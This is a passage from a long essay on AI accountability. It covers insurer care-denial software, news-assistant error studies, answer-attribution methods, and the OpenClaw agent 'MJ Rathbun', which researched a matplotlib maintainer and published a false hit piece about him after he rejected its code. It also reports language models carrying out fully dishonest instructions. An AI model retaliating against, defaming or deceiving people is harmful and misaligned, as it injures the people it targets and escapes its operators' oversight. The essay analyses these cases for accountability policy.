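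The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in control. Public attention focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

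Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a NaviHealth case manager, fits part of this description. Patients told her, "You're going to cut my funding," and some relatives screamed at her. She told them that she was only a messenger and that a physician reviewer made the final decision. NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for late paperwork and for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay. Lynch took much of the anger but not the legal blame, since the lawsuit names three companies and no employee.

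The physician reviewers are more exposed to the kind of blame Elish describes. If doctors make every decision, every wrongful denial is a doctor's mistake, and neither the software nor the target is at fault. A reviewer who approves estimates without checking them deserves some of that blame. But the people who set the target and the reviewers' workload would escape it, even though they influenced the number of denials more than any single doctor did.

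### An experiment on delegating dishonesty

Lanier insists that some human has to be responsible for what an AI does. But a person can be responsible for an AI's actions and still behave badly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested how people behave when a machine acts for them.

Participants watched die rolls and earned more money for higher reported numbers, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

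| Who reported, and how | What the participant chose | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | The number to report | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | What to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Which set of examples it learned from, ranging from honest to dishonest | About half |
| A machine given a goal | A setting between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | 12% to 16% |

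The first experiment had 597 participants, about 150 per condition, so chance can't account for differences this large. In a second, with 801 participants, delegation was optional and the pattern was similar. In later experiments people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest ones.

Responsibility in this experiment is easy to assign. The machine had no stake in the money, and participants who turned the setting towards profit got the result that the setting implied. That supports the view that responsibility stays with the user. But most people were willing to choose "profit", although very few would report a six after seeing a two. This shows that people can remain responsible and still behave much worse, particularly when they can ask for an outcome without spelling out the lie.

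NaviHealth's targets resemble the profit setting in that a manager who asks for stays within 1% of the estimate never has to tell anyone to send home a woman who can't dress herself. The executive sets the goal, and Lynch's role is closer to that of the language models, although unlike them she sometimes objected.

The comparison is limited because the participants were playing for small sums, their lies cost the researchers money at most, and they had no professional duties or colleagues. They also knew the true number on the die, whereas nobody knows exactly how many days of care a shoulder injury needs. An executive may sincerely believe that shorter stays are better for patients, and some are, since most people would rather be at home and nursing homes carry a risk of infection. The experiment makes it plausible that vague goals encourage wrongdoing in companies, but it does not show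 that anyone at NaviHealth intended a wrongful denial.

### A record of approvals

According to the provenance argument, harms go unanswered because nobody can trace who did what, but at NaviHealth people could trace a great deal. Case managers had to log each conversation for managers to audit. Walter's file contained the estimate, the date and the medical director's reasons. There was a record of approvals at almost every step, but she still had no one who would answer for the decision.

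A record of approvals shows who agreed to a decision, but accountability also requires that the person could have refused and must answer for the decision if it was wrong. The case managers could recommend more care, but reviewers could overrule them. The reviewers could refuse, but some apparently didn't read the evidence. The insurer, which had the final responsibility to pay, had hired another company to assess the patient. When Walter won, the insurer had to pay for care it should have covered in the first place, which gives it little reason to decide more carefully next time. Stricter liability might change that incentive.

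Patients often couldn't see the records either. A lawyer who represents them told Ross and Herman that she often found the nH Predict report only after filing a legal complaint, though NaviHealth said it routinely shared the findings. Glennette Kell, another patient in the lawsuit, alleges that after each denial she asked which doctor had decided she no longer needed care, and the company refused to tell her. UnitedHealth answers that it doesn't know enough to say whether this is true.

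Defenders of the provenance argument have a good reply. They ask for context as well as a list of names, and a file that says "16.6 days, approved" has almost none. An adequate record would contain at least the following:

- The estimate should come with its range, the version of the software, and a description of the earlier patients behind it. NaviHealth has not disclosed exactly where its data came from. The physician Ziad Obermeyer pointed out that people sometimes leave nursing homes because they can't pay, so a short stay in the data may reflect poverty rather than a quick recovery.
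- The patient's condition on the day of the decision should appear next to each Medicare criterion, including any notes that count against ending care.
- The reviewer should state which documents they read and give a reason that would still make sense if someone deleted the estimate.
- The file should show who could have extended the stay and which performance targets applied to them.
- It should record what happened afterwards, such as a successful appeal or a return to hospital, so that somebody can check whether the estimates are too short.

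The patient should receive all of this before payment stops. Such a record would make it much harder for the company to attribute a decision to a doctor who had only repeated the estimate. It would also let an auditor compare thousands of cases. If payment nearly always ended within a day of the estimate, the doctors were probably adding very little, because the end dates should spread out around the estimates when doctors judge each patient's condition.

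But this reply can't fully explain what happened to Walter, because the context was available. When the medical director wrote that she had recovered, there were already notes about her pain and her inability to dress. Nobody with the power to keep paying acted on them.

Medicare has since tried to impose a duty to do so. Since January 2024, its rules have required insurers to judge each patient's individual circumstances. The agency told STAT that a prediction alone cannot justify ending care and that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. Insurers can still use a prediction alongside other grounds. The medical director in Walter's case had also asserted that she no longer met the criteria, so a reviewer could write the same thing today and appear to comply.

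## AI answers to news questions and the missing record of sources

nH Predict's estimates reached patients through case managers and doctors who could, at least in principle, have questioned them. A chatbot's answer about the news goes straight to the reader, and the links beneath it are usually the only record of where it came from. Few people get news this way, but the number is growing. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) covers a Reuters Institute survey in which weekly use of AI for news in six countries rose from 3% in 2024 to 9% in 2026. Of the people who use it for news, 72% said they trust the answers.

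### The broadcasters' test

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested whether such trust is justified. For their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

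Journalists then scored 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for problems of five kinds:

- inaccuracy, including misquotation
- sources that were missing or did not support the claim
- opinion presented as fact
- editorialising, which means adding a judgement that the cited source does not contain
- too little context for a non-expert to understand the answer without being misled

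A problem counted as significant if it had a material effect. An inaccuracy, for example, counted if it could materially mislead the reader. Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some size. Sourcing was the most common failure, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

| Answers with a significant problem | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini |
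|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% |
| Sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% |
| Factual accuracy, leaving out misquotations | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| Context | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% |

Gemini produced more than half of all the sourcing failures, and without it the overall rate would have been about 18%. It often named a source, as in "according to Radio France", but gave no link or linked to another organization's website. The EBU and BBC suspect that their request for particular sources may have prompted this, in which case ordinary users would see it less often.

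Gemini also made the fewest serious factual errors, excluding misquotations. An assistant can therefore document its sources very poorly and still be about as accurate as its rivals. But its readers are worse off because they can't tell which 14% of the answers are wrong.

The journalists who scored the answers work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience, and hiding the assistants' names doesn't remove that conflict of interest. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, perhaps partly because some journalists judged more strictly. The test also had no comparison group, such as a page of search results scored in the same way, so we can't tell from the 45% whether people would be better informed without the assistants.

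A smaller test did make that comparison. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The chatbots' better performance is a problem for the provenance argument, because search results have almost perfect provenance. Each one links to the page it came from, but the reader has to work out which pages are false.

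### Whether newer models do better

The EBU and BBC don't appear to have repeated their study in 2026. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, said the participants were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still reported the October 2025 figures in July. The 45% figure therefore describes assistants that ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

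There is one comparison over time within the study itself. The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, and among its answers the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in six months. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance is an unlikely explanation. Easier questions may explain some of the fall, because the second round probably included fewer fast-moving stories. A better model is also not the obvious explanation for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o both times. Its accuracy didn't improve but its sourcing did, which suggests that OpenAI changed how the product searches and cites. (OpenAI also updated GPT-4o without renaming it, so the model may have helped.)

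A Polish research organisation, Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, presented a repeat of the study in January 2026, with 60 questions each for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*, reports significant errors in 46% of answers and serious sourcing problems in 27%, and calls the results similar to the international ones, but they may be worse. The 27% seems to be the average for ChatGPT and Perplexity alone, since the entry for Gemini is "no sources". The EBU and BBC counted an answer without a direct source as a significant failure, so if Gemini never gave a direct source, the Polish sourcing figure under their rule would be about 52%. The repeat can't show whether newer models did better, because Markowska doesn't name the model versions and the Polish team also asked about women's magazines and specialist publications, where errors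 were more common than in national news.

The more recent *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers ten weeks in which staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and dates the start to mid-July 2026. The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-known falsehoods, but they still gave old information as if it were current. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. ChatGPT had made the same kind of mistake in the 2025 test, when it said Pope Francis, who had died the month before, was the current pope.

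Questions about elections seem to be harder for chatbots. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, which relies on The Japan Times, describes how Forum AI, a startup that evaluates models, tested eight chatbots before the American midterm elections. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the last day to apply for a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. The chatbots also credited candidates, officials and observers hundreds of times with words they had not said. The near-40% error rate isn't comparable with the EBU and BBC's 45%, because Forum AI counted any factual error and asked about different topics.

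The clearest evidence that more capable models help comes from ChatEurope (2026), a European news project whose chatbot answers only from articles supplied by its media partners. The team first used the fastest model available and found that its answers left out details from the articles. They then switched to a slower, more capable model and report that the answers improved considerably. The chatbot still used the same kind of sources and still had to link to them, so the improvement probably came from the model. This counts against any version of the provenance argument in which more capability only makes matters worse.

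But a more capable model still can't use articles that newsrooms block it from reading. Researchers at McGill University tracked chatbots during the 2026 election in Quebec, where almost all newsrooms block them. Global News' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* reports that 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice in the last three weeks of the campaign came from a hobby website built with AI and full of errors. A better model might have recognised the site as unreliable, but it would still have had no access to most of the local reporting. The broadcasters in the 2025 test had lifted their blocks, so the results may overstate how well assistants perform where newsrooms keep theirs.

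### How a real link can mislead

When the BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot replied that "A vaccine trial is underway in Oxford" and linked to a real BBC article, but the article was from 2006.

The error is in the tense of "is underway", which refers to 2006 in an article from that year but to 2025 in an answer written then. Copilot could therefore have copied the sentence perfectly and still made a false claim. A checker who asks only whether the cited page contains the claim would approve the answer.

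A source can also lose its meaning when its date is correct. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that, of 219 "analyzed" extreme weather events in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. The source gave three numbers. Researchers had recorded 219 disasters, they had enough information to study 29 of them in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. ChatGPT dropped the 29 and attached the word "analyzed" to the wrong total, which turned 86% into 11%. (Neither is the right figure for all 219, because the 29 were not a random sample.)

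Sometimes no source contains the claim. Full Fact asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, and on 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out that it had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes people who arrived on 1 August. Even with genuine links to both original figures, a reader would have had to redo the sum to find the mistake.

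*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Journalists in the EBU and BBC study reported that checking one answer properly could take several hours. Links are therefore more useful to someone investigating an error afterwards than to a reader about to act on the answer.

### Four ways to connect an answer to its origins

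Most assistants cite pages they have retrieved. The software turns the question into a web search and copies passages from the results into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model writes an answer and marks which passage supports each statement, and the interface turns the marks into links. If the software takes the addresses from the search results, a link proves that the page exists and that the system found it.

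A citation in an AI answer doesn't prove that the cited page supports the statement. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, complained of "ceremonial citations" that lend an answer authority without supporting it. Even when the page does support the statement, the model may have written the statement from what it learned in training and then attached a page that happened to agree. Wallat and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. If the model writes the web address itself, the page may not exist. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, found that assistants had invented links, and it feared readers might think it had removed stories.

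Matching an answer against the training data can find sources that the assistant never cited. OLMoTrace, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's own OLMo models in a few seconds:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, using an index of every position in the text.
2. It keeps the stretches least likely to match by accident. To estimate this, it multiplies together how common each word is, so long phrases with rare words come first.
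3. It retrieves documents that contain those stretches.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the whole conversation.

A match proves that those exact words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as either causes of the answer or evidence for it. For example, "A vaccine trial is underway" probably appears on many pages about many vaccines. The method also misses paraphrases and requires access to the complete training data, which most companies keep secret.

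ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2024, tests which parts of the prompt an answer depended on. It removes random sets of sentences from the prompt and, each time, calculates how likely the model would have been to produce the same answer. A retrieved article with 20 sentences has more than a million possible combinations, but a few dozen are often enough. It then fits a simple equation:

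log-odds of the answer ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* stays in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't, the weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much that sentence contributed, and *b* is a constant. The log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the answer. The method assumes that most of the weights are zero.

Suppose somebody had applied this to the bird flu answer. With the whole article in the prompt, the model might have had an 80% chance of writing that a trial is underway. Removing the sentence about the trial might have cut that chance to 2%, while removing the line with the date might have left it at 80%. The first result would show that the claim came from the article. The second would suggest that the model had not used the date, which is what went wrong.

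ContextCite can't show that a sentence is true or that the model understood it. Its weights can also mislead when an article repeats information. If the article gives its date twice, the model needs only one of the two lines, but the equation adds up separate contributions, so it splits the date's effect between them and makes each line look less important than the date is. The BBC couldn't run it on Copilot because ContextCite requires the probability of a particular answer under many altered prompts, though Microsoft could if it controls the model.

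The most ambitious method estimates how much a single training example influenced the answer. The obvious way would be to remove the example, train the model again and compare the results, but nobody can afford to do that for each of several billion documents. Influence functions, an older idea from statistics, approximate the result without retraining:

influence of example *z* on answer *q* ≈ −∇*f*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

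∇*L*(*z*) is how the model's error on the example changes as its numerical settings change, and ∇*f*(*q*) is how the log-probability of the answer changes. *H* measures how sharply the total error curves around the trained settings, which affects how far they would move if one example counted slightly more in training.

A model with only one setting, a number, shows how this works and where it goes wrong. Training picks the number with the smallest average squared error on the examples 10, 10, 10 and 30, which is their average, 15. If we remove the 30 and retrain, the setting falls by 5, to 10. The influence function predicts a fall of a quarter of the distance between 30 and 15, which is 3.75. With millions of examples, this error almost disappears. Large neural networks introduce other errors, because researchers have to approximate *H* and training usually stops before it reaches the best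 settings. *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) found that the estimates often match retraining poorly for such networks, although they answer a related question fairly well.

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated which training documents most influenced the answers of models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the most influential documents tended to share ideas with the answer rather than exact phrases, and influence was spread over many documents, so there may often be no single source to name. Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that keyword search was better than influence estimates at finding documents that state a given fact. A document can influence an answer without supporting it, for instance by teaching the model how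 news reports usually sound.

### What developers must disclose about training data

People have long complained that training data is poorly documented, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues wanted developers to gather only as much data as they could document. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, audited more than 1,800 text datasets that developers use to adapt language models to particular tasks. It found that on popular sites hosting such datasets, more than 70% of the entries gave no licence, and more than half of the licences listed were wrong, often because they allowed more than the dataset's creators had intended.

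The researchers then traced the datasets back to their creators and cut the share without a licence to about 30%. Most of the missing information had therefore existed, but people had lost it as they copied and combined datasets. The datasets in the study were curated, however, and text scraped from the open web is harder to trace. A developer can learn from a correct licence how it may use the data, but not whether the data is accurate or up to date.

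Two disclosure laws now apply. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its template asks for the following:

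- the kinds of data, such as text or images, and their approximate amounts
- the names of large public datasets
- whether the provider licensed data from others, used data from its own customers or generated data with AI
- the top 10% of website domains by the amount of content scraped from them (for smaller companies, 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer)
- how the provider respected copyright owners' refusals and removed illegal content

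California's law, known as AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including where the data came from, when they collected it, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. The law doesn't require a list of websites and sets no penalty of its own.

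A newspaper could use the EU summary to check whether a company had scraped its site heavily, which is much of the summary's purpose. Neither law would have helped with the bird flu answer, because both cover training data, and the article from 2006 was a source that Copilot cited when it answered. The same is true of the hobby website in Quebec. The EBU and BBC want clear citations in an agreed format and regular publication of error rates by language and country, which would address the problem more directly.

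### Trade secrets, privacy and scale

Developers object that their choice of training data is a trade secret. Two companies with similar computers and methods may get different results because one chose better data, and a full list would let the other copy it. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, partly on this ground. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, noting that xAI had described its secrets mostly in abstract terms.

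The objection gives some reason not to publish a complete list with exact proportions, which neither law requires. It gives much less reason not to show the details in confidence to a regulator or an auditor. Secrecy can also protect a company from claims it ought to face. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors' lawyers learned the extent of the downloading through the lawsuit, and few authors can afford to bring one.

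Privacy is a more difficult objection, because a record detailed enough to trace an answer may expose the people in the data. A tool like OLMoTrace shows users passages from the training documents, which could include someone's old forum post about an illness. Publishing the names of websites instead of their contents avoids most of this exposure. But if the person asks the developer to delete the post, the developer needs some record of what it deleted to show later that it complied. A code computed from the text, like the hash in signed image metadata, could serve as that record without storing the text in readable form. Using such a code would not remove what the model has already learned from the post.

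Developers' easiest objection to keeping records is scale, which is a much bigger obstacle for some records than for others. The training data that OLMoTrace searches contains about 3.2 billion documents. If a developer stored 200 bytes for each one, enough for a typical web address, a date and a short code, the record would take about 640 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary disk. Developers can record this cheaply during collection, but finding out who owns the rights to each document, or whether its author copied it from another site, is expensive and often impossible. Estimating the influence of billions of documents on every answer is also far too slow for a chatbot that has to reply within seconds.

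For news, the records that are easy to provide would be a good start. An assistant could show the date of each source next to the claim it supports, which requires no access to the training data and reveals no trade secret. A reader who saw "2006" beside the vaccine trial would know how old the source was without opening it.

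## The software agent whose operator was unknown

In February 2026 an AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, in a public article, and for almost a week nobody could tell him whose agent it was. People who get a wrong answer from Copilot or Gemini at least know which company to complain to.

### The article and the search for its owner

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, free software for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four posts about the case, that coding agents had led to so many poor contributions that the project now required any new code to involve a human who understood the change. An account called crabby-rathbun, under the name MJ Rathbun, then submitted a small change to make the software faster. The change was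 a response to a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had spent longer writing up that task than the change itself would have taken him, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. He closed the submission.

On 11 February the agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own website. It had searched Shambaugh's past work and looked up personal information about him, and it wrote that he had rejected the code out of prejudice, insecurity and a wish to protect "his little fiefdom". Some of the article's details were false. The agent soon posted an apology, but the article stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its article rather than his account.

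MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to accounts and tools and lets it work unattended. Anyone can install it on their own computer without registering, so there was no list of owners. Shambaugh asked the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. Meanwhile, he reconstructed what the account had done from public records on GitHub, the website that hosts matplotlib's code. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the article eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was running by itself, though he accepted that somebody might have started it with instructions to retaliate against anyone who got in its way.

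The operator came forward anonymously six days after the article appeared. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they apologised, called the project a "social experiment" and denied having commissioned the article or read it before publication. As quoted by Shambaugh, their statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding lines make it nearly certain that a "not" is missing, but the error matters because the operator's word is almost the only evidence of whether they told the agent what to say.

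Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to run the agent to prove it by posting a unique code on one of its accounts. The person who came forward could post on the agent's blog, so they evidently controlled the agent, but this doesn't prove that what they wrote there is true. They may have invented the instructions they published, and there are no public logs of what the agent did outside GitHub.

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. He points out that the research and the long posts came too quickly for a person to have done them by hand, which supports the first explanation. The operator waited six days and stayed anonymous, which counts against it. These odds are the victim's own judgement, and nobody else has seen enough evidence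 to correct them.

### A detailed record without a name

Of the cases so far, this one best supports the provenance argument. Frances Walter's file recorded who had approved the end of her care, and Moffatt knew from the start that the chatbot belonged to Air Canada. Shambaugh had the article's text, its publication time and the account's submission history, but nothing that linked the account to a person. He therefore had nobody to ask for an explanation, a correction or money, and even strict liability could not help him without a defendant.

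AI-written falsehoods about Shambaugh reached the public a second time that week, when Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story and attributed to him quotations that an AI system had made up. This time he knew whom to hold responsible. The site withdrew the article and admitted what had happened, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh argues that Ars Technica corrected itself because it had a reputation to lose, whereas nobody could apply that pressure to an unknown operator.

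He also wrote that it is practically impossible to find out whose computer an OpenClaw agent runs on, which slightly overstates the difficulty. In the United States, a person can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask a court to order a website to disclose what it knows about an account. But this takes money and often months, and GitHub might have had little more than a throwaway email address. The operator had also given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

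Shambaugh eventually received an explanation, which Moffatt did not get from Air Canada, but he had no way to check whether it was true. Unlike Moffatt, he received no compensation.

### What the operator asked for and what the agent added

If the operator's account is accurate, the work divided like this:

| | From the operator | From the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes | The choice of this project and this task |
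| Writing | Set up a website and blog often about the work | An article about a named person, with research into his past |
| Dealing with people | "you respond, dont ask me" | Accusations of prejudice, and a link to them in the discussion |
| Character | At least some lines of a file describing its personality | Possibly other lines of the same file |

The personality file, written in plain English, included the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down". It also contained instructions not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, and described everything else as "fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary this was, because getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate tricks to get round its safety training. OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator did not know when the lines about not standing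 down and championing free speech had appeared. So it isn't clear whether a person or the agent wrote some of the most relevant instructions.

In a comment under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg treated the agent as a tool. He wrote that AI cannot assume responsibility "any more than a typewriter can", so any blame belongs to the human. He also pointed out that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing its instructions. Feenberg is right about blame, and his suspicion was reasonable. But if the operator's account is even roughly true, the typewriter is a poor comparison, because a typewriter's owner decides whom to write about and this operator did not.

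The operator could have edited the file, required the agent to ask before publishing, or switched it off. These remedies are easier than those most employers have, yet a comment from the agent's account argued that an operator is less responsible than an employer because an employer can retrain or dismiss a subordinate. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be switched off, and the account then stopped posting.

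The best reason to blame the operator is what they did after the article appeared, regardless of who wrote which instruction. By their own account, they learned that people had reacted badly to the article, told the agent "you should act more professional", and did nothing more. They then left the agent running for days and have never explained why.

### What an agent identifier would contain

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed a way to connect agents with the people behind them before OpenClaw existed. (Alan Chan also led the earlier paper on degrees of agency.) Their ID belongs to an "instance", roughly one user's continuous session with a system, because two people can make the same model behave very differently. It consists of a unique string of characters and some information attached to it. For companies that run AI systems for others, they tentatively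 suggest including or linking to:

- a system card, the document in which a developer describes a system and its tests
- a database of incidents involving the system
- the IDs of the instance that created this one and of any it has created

The last item matters when one agent starts many others. In their example, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents with several companies to place the calls. Each sub-agent gives the telephone company an ID that refers to the original agent, so investigators who trace one call can find the agent behind all of them, and then its user.

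The company running the system would issue the ID and sign it with a secret key, much as image generators sign metadata. The services that the agent uses, such as a bank or a website, would need to check that nobody had altered the ID, that the named company had issued it, and that it belonged to this agent and not to another one using a copy. Signatures and similar methods can deal with much of this, but they can't ensure that the information in the ID is correct. For example, Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

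The basic ID that Chan and colleagues propose does not name the user. They would add the user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as control of critical infrastructure, and might let only the authorities see it. A car's number plate is similar, because any witness can report the number but only some people can look up the owner. They recommend limited trials of IDs in settings where agents make large payments or contact people, rather than a universal requirement. Agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

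Other proposals address how to identify agents like MJ Rathbun. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one domain, from global ones, which work across the internet. The name crabby-rathbun was local to GitHub, and the same agent could have used another name elsewhere. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving a copied agent its own ID because it will diverge from the original over time.

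*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours cryptographic identifiers that don't depend on any central provider. Such an identifier could prove that the same key holder submitted the code and published the article, but nobody doubted that. Shambaugh needed a link to a human being, which requires someone to have checked that person's identity and kept a record.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. Twelve were chat products, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 automated business tasks.

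- For 21 of the 30, they found no documented practice of telling users or other people by default that they were dealing with an AI.
- Seven had published stable technical details that let a website recognise the agent. Six used settings that made their traffic resemble an ordinary person's browser.
- Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that a website could verify where they came from.
- For 25 of the 30, the developers had disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

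The researchers relied on public information and correspondence and didn't test the agents' behaviour, so a missing document doesn't prove that a developer lacks the practice it would describe. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The sample is weighted towards large companies and popular products, and its cutoff came about a month before OpenClaw drew wide attention, so it is weak evidence about agents that hobbyists run at home.

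MJ Rathbun did better on the first point than most of these products, because its website identified it as an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh closed its submission for that reason. A law requiring AI systems to disclose that they are AI would have made no difference to him.

### Agents that leave the identifier out

Someone who runs an agent at home can omit the ID. Chan and colleagues admit they hadn't worked out the details for such agents. They suggest a free automated service that issues IDs, like the one that issues security certificates to websites, and pressure from the services that agents need. An agent on a home computer still needs an account to publish an article, send a message or pay for something, and whoever provides the account can restrict agents that have no ID.

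This would work better against carelessness than against malice. If the explanation Shambaugh thinks most likely is correct, the operator wasn't trying to hurt anyone and might well have filled in a form to get the agent onto GitHub. But if the operator ordered the attack, they could have presented the account as a human's. To prevent that, GitHub would have to make every user, not just those running agents, prove that they are human or even say who they are.

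Such a rule would threaten anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because anonymity protects people with unpopular views from retaliation. Someone who uses an agent to help criticise an employer or a government has the same reason to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues warn that thieves could steal a database linking IDs to users, and that governments could force companies to reveal who is using an agent. A record of what an agent did and when could identify its user even without a name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

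One answer is to show the public only a number and let a court decide when to release the name. American courts already have tests for deciding when to identify an anonymous speaker. Under *Dendrite v. Doe*, a New Jersey case from 2001, a plaintiff must first try to notify the speaker and produce evidence for the claim. This protects people reasonably well where courts are independent, but it does little for a dissident whose government controls the courts.

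Requiring IDs only for payments and contact with people would reduce the danger to speech. But it might not have covered most of the harm here, since an article on a website is neither a payment nor contact with a person. Shambaugh never insisted that the operator be named. He had found clues about the operator's location and background, but he didn't publish them because he thought a witch hunt would do no good.

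### Operators without control, and duties on hosts

A registered operator may also have little control over the agent, which might rewrite its own instructions or follow commands that a stranger has hidden in a web page. A thief could attach a stolen ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues worry that innocent users could then face accusations they lack the means to contest, and say investigators should not rely on an ID alone.

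These are good reasons not to treat a registered name as proof of guilt. But operators often choose to have little control, as this one did by telling the agent not to ask before responding. If Shambaugh had known the operator's name, he could have asked a court for the operator's messages to the agent, and a judge could have decided whether the operator had been careless, malicious or unlucky.

Shambaugh wants rules on identification, operator liability and platform duties. In this case the most useful duty would probably have fallen on GitHub, which hosted both the rejected code and the agent's website. Its terms of service have long required a human to set up any automated account, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. So GitHub's rules already made somebody responsible for MJ Rathbun, but Shambaugh couldn't reach that person.

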